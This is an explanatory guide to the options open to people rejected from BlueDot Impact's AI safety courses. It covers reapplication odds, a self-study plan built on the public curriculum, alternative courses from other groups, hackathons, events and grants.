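A rejected applicant can apply again. In its 2024 governance advice, BlueDot Impact suggested that people planning several years of unrelated work wait to apply until they were closer to starting in AI governance, but added that there was "no harm in applying in this round and reapplying again". Jones told the organiser from Hungary that BlueDot often accepts people on, say, their third or fourth application, after they have improved.

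The organiser thought it would have been better if these people had got in the first time, so that they could get involved as early as possible. Those who spent the delay learning how AI models work probably got more out of the course when they finally took it. But if Jones was right that many missed applicants simply wrote poor applications, some of them waited months and only learned to write a clearer application.

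BlueDot does not seem to have published any waiting period or limit on repeat applications. In *Faked Out*, an applicant with over a decade of work in safety and risk quotes the email rejecting them from the technical course. BlueDot wrote that it could not offer a place "in this round", give individual feedback or reconsider its decision, and linked to a post of general advice, so for most people a new application is the only way to get a different answer. The applicant had waited a few months for the email, and monthly courses are less help to someone who waits that long to hear back.

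### The odds over several attempts

The alignment course accepted 28% of applicants in early 2025. If each application had an independent 28% chance of success, someone who applied three times would have about a 63% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72).

An applicant's attempts are not independent. Someone rejected for a vague plan will probably be rejected again if they send the same plan a month later. Scoring by language model may make a second rejection more likely, because more consistent scores reduce the chance of a lucky second reading.

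Suppose that a fifth of first-time applicants are strong and have an 80% chance of admission on each attempt, while the rest have a 15% chance. The acceptance rate for first applications is still 28%. But most of the strong applicants get in on their first attempt, so nearly everyone who reapplies is from the weaker group.

| Illustrative chance of an offer | Everyone has the same odds | Mix of strong and weak applicants |
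|---|---|---|
| First application | 28% | 28% |
| Second, after one rejection | 28% | 19% |
| Third, after two rejections | 28% | 16% |
| At least one offer in three attempts | 63% | 51% |

In this example, a weak applicant who changes nothing has a 39% chance of getting in within three attempts. If they improve enough after the first rejection to have a 40% chance on each later attempt, the total rises to 69%. BlueDot has not published success rates for repeat applicants, so outsiders can't tell how steep the real decline is.

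Some rejected applicants are better suited to a different course or a professional qualification. BlueDot Impact recommends its AGI Strategy course to technical applicants who don't yet have a good sense of what it would mean for AI to go well. It directs people who need to help their employer comply with AI rules to professional qualifications such as the AIGP, a certificate in AI governance from the privacy association IAPP.

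### Studying the public curriculum

A researcher commenting on the Hungarian organiser's post said they occasionally suggested a BlueDot course to newcomers but far more often pointed them to the curriculum, which they thought had become the default introductory reading in AI safety. The organiser replied that they did the same, but that a live course was better for people who could take one.

A rejected applicant can study all the set material alone, which accounts for 15 of the 25 hours in AGI Strategy. They miss the ten hours of discussion, the deadlines, the contacts and the certificate. The certificate is probably the smallest loss, at least for a later application, since BlueDot Impact tells applicants "We don't care about your CV."

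The discussions may be harder to replace. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer writes that the discussions made the material stick in a way that solo reading doesn't, and that the regular sessions kept them on track through a busy few weeks. But the engineer also says that the unit on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, changed what they were working on. Anyone can read the material for that unit. This is one satisfied graduate's account, and the engineer could not compare the two formats because they had not taken the same course alone.

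Many people don't finish a course even when they study with a group. AI Safety Collab (2025), a network that runs introductory courses jointly with local groups, reported that 54% of participants in recent cohorts completed the course. Someone studying alone is probably more likely to stop, because they have no group to let down.

### A ten-week plan

A rejected applicant could work through AGI Strategy in five weeks and spend another five on a project.

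BlueDot Impact divides the curriculum into these units, which a reader could take one a week:

1. The race to build AGI, what is at stake and why competitors find it hard to coordinate.
2. What drives AI progress and how it could speed up.
3. Routes to harm, including loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse.
4. Strategies for managing the transition to AGI, and objections to them.
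5. Choosing a focus, making a plan and, optionally, writing a one-page summary.

Reading without writing makes it easy to overestimate how much one has understood, so it helps to answer each exercise in full before looking at a sample answer. BlueDot Impact lets anyone reuse its exercises, sample answers and discussion documents. An applicant can use the discussion documents for an hour's call at a fixed time each week with a friend or colleague doing the same unit, which also gives them both a deadline. The applicant should have written their own assessment of the situation by the end of the fourth unit and a plan by the end of the fifth, and both are useful for a new application.

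A rejected applicant's project can be small. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* gives participants 25 hours over five weeks. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and fixed problems in TransformerLens, a software library for studying what happens inside language models. For people who can't code, BlueDot suggests a written project, such as a blog post about ways they could contribute to AI safety.

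The applicant should also be able to explain whatever they make. *Faked Out* describes how its writer built a mobile app with the AI coding tool Claude Code but couldn't answer when a friend asked how the same code ran on both iPhones and Android phones. After reading BlueDot's general advice, the writer accepted that they had not been technically ready. AI can produce working software for someone who doesn't understand it, so a finished app is weak evidence of skill. A short explanation of how a small neural network learns, written by an applicant who has trained one, would be more convincing.

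Meeting with three or four people instead of one would help the application further. If applicants lead discussions and explain technical concepts in them, BlueDot sees this as a sign of technical readiness as well as commitment. Jacob gave similar advice to people rejected from Lateral Workshop, asking applicants to mention whether they had run a Saturday reading group or taken time off work to study.

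In the new application, the applicant can link to the project, name the next step in their plan and say what they have done since the last attempt. Ten weeks of preparation would not guarantee a place, but even if BlueDot rejects them again, they will have learned most of what the course teaches and have a piece of work to show to someone else.

### Courses run by other groups

People who want a live group can join one elsewhere without waiting for BlueDot. The Hungarian organiser reported that many highly motivated people from around the world were grateful for AI Safety Hungary's online course because BlueDot had rejected them or they had missed its deadline. This is a favourable account from someone who helped to build the group, and it includes no numbers, but it does show that some rejected applicants found another place to study.

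AI Safety Hungary was still active in January 2026, when it was recruiting an operations lead. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, lists the Hungarian group's course as active and lasting eight weeks, plus an optional four-week project. Participants in courses on CeSIA's list can earn a certificate if they attend at least 80% of sessions, read the textbook and submit a final project or an equivalent contribution.

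AI Safety Collab's last introductory course ran from 26 January to 1 March 2026. Participants had an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten. The network could not afford to pay facilitators. According to the Hungarian organiser, it had taken about 400 participants by March 2025 for the price of a premium Zoom account.

The network's most recent course, the Better Futures Fellowship (2026), is not open to people who are new to both effective altruism and AI safety. It began on 31 August and is about how to make the future as good as possible if humanity survives. If the network keeps to last winter's calendar, applications for another introductory course would close in mid-January.

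AI Safety Collab also turns people away. The website of its Better Futures Fellowship lists 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 rounds of various courses. A little over 42% of applicants therefore took part, though the acceptance rate may have been higher, because some people were probably accepted but never started.

A rejected applicant could also try a course run by a university group. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) shares BlueDot's old course name but has its own eight-week curriculum. It has no work between meetings, so it would suit someone who struggles to read alone. It also requires an application, and the deadline for its online summer round was 22 May.

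These local courses vary more in quality than BlueDot's. Even the Hungarian organiser thought most people should usually go to BlueDot unless a local group could serve them adequately. The organiser thought this required someone experienced enough to give good career advice, a course run well enough not to put professionals off, and other members with a similar background. By that standard, a student organiser new to AI safety should not recruit someone over 30 to be the only professional in the group. Younger applicants may lose little by taking a local course, because BlueDot prefers professionals.

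A rejected applicant who can't find a suitable group can start one with BlueDot's materials, as long as they credit BlueDot and don't use its name in a way that suggests it is the organiser. BlueDot's facilitator training materials are also online. Members can mention the group if they later apply to BlueDot, though BlueDot doesn't promise them a place. BlueDot also asks organisers to tell it about standout participants, which may matter most for people who do better in discussion than in a written application.

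### Introductions, events and grants

Rejected applicants can take *The Future of AI*, BlueDot Impact's short self-paced introduction, which is open to anyone. It suits people who were rejected because they had barely started thinking about risks from AI. Anyone who has already done the reading for AGI Strategy would learn little from it.

Several events offer some of the contact with others that self-study lacks. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Club*, which meets online, reached its 34th session in 2026. Meetings start with a summary or presentation of a paper, so people who haven't read it can follow. An open discussion comes next. People only need to register to attend.

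Hackathons, where people work on a project for a day or a few days, can also provide a deadline. In the EA Forum thread *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, a commenter recommended those run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, because anyone can join and a good project is something to put on a CV and discuss at an interview. *Hackathon*, an event at the London Initiative for Safe AI, was aimed at people who felt everyone else was ahead of them. It required no technical skills and offered smaller tasks for people not ready for a big project.

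Two of BlueDot Impact's other programs also select their participants. The *AI Risk Content Hackathon*, a one-day event for making videos about AI risk, invited "anyone", but the host had to approve each registration. The Project Sprint gives priority to graduates of the technical course but will consider people who can show equivalent knowledge, so someone who has studied the curriculum on their own could apply without having been admitted to the course.

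Someone BlueDot Impact has rejected from a course could still ask it for a grant, for example to fund their reading group. BlueDot says that grant applicants don't need to have taken one of its courses. Its Rapid Grants provide up to $20,000 to run a project, host an event or test an idea. People can apply at any time, and BlueDot decides who gets one.
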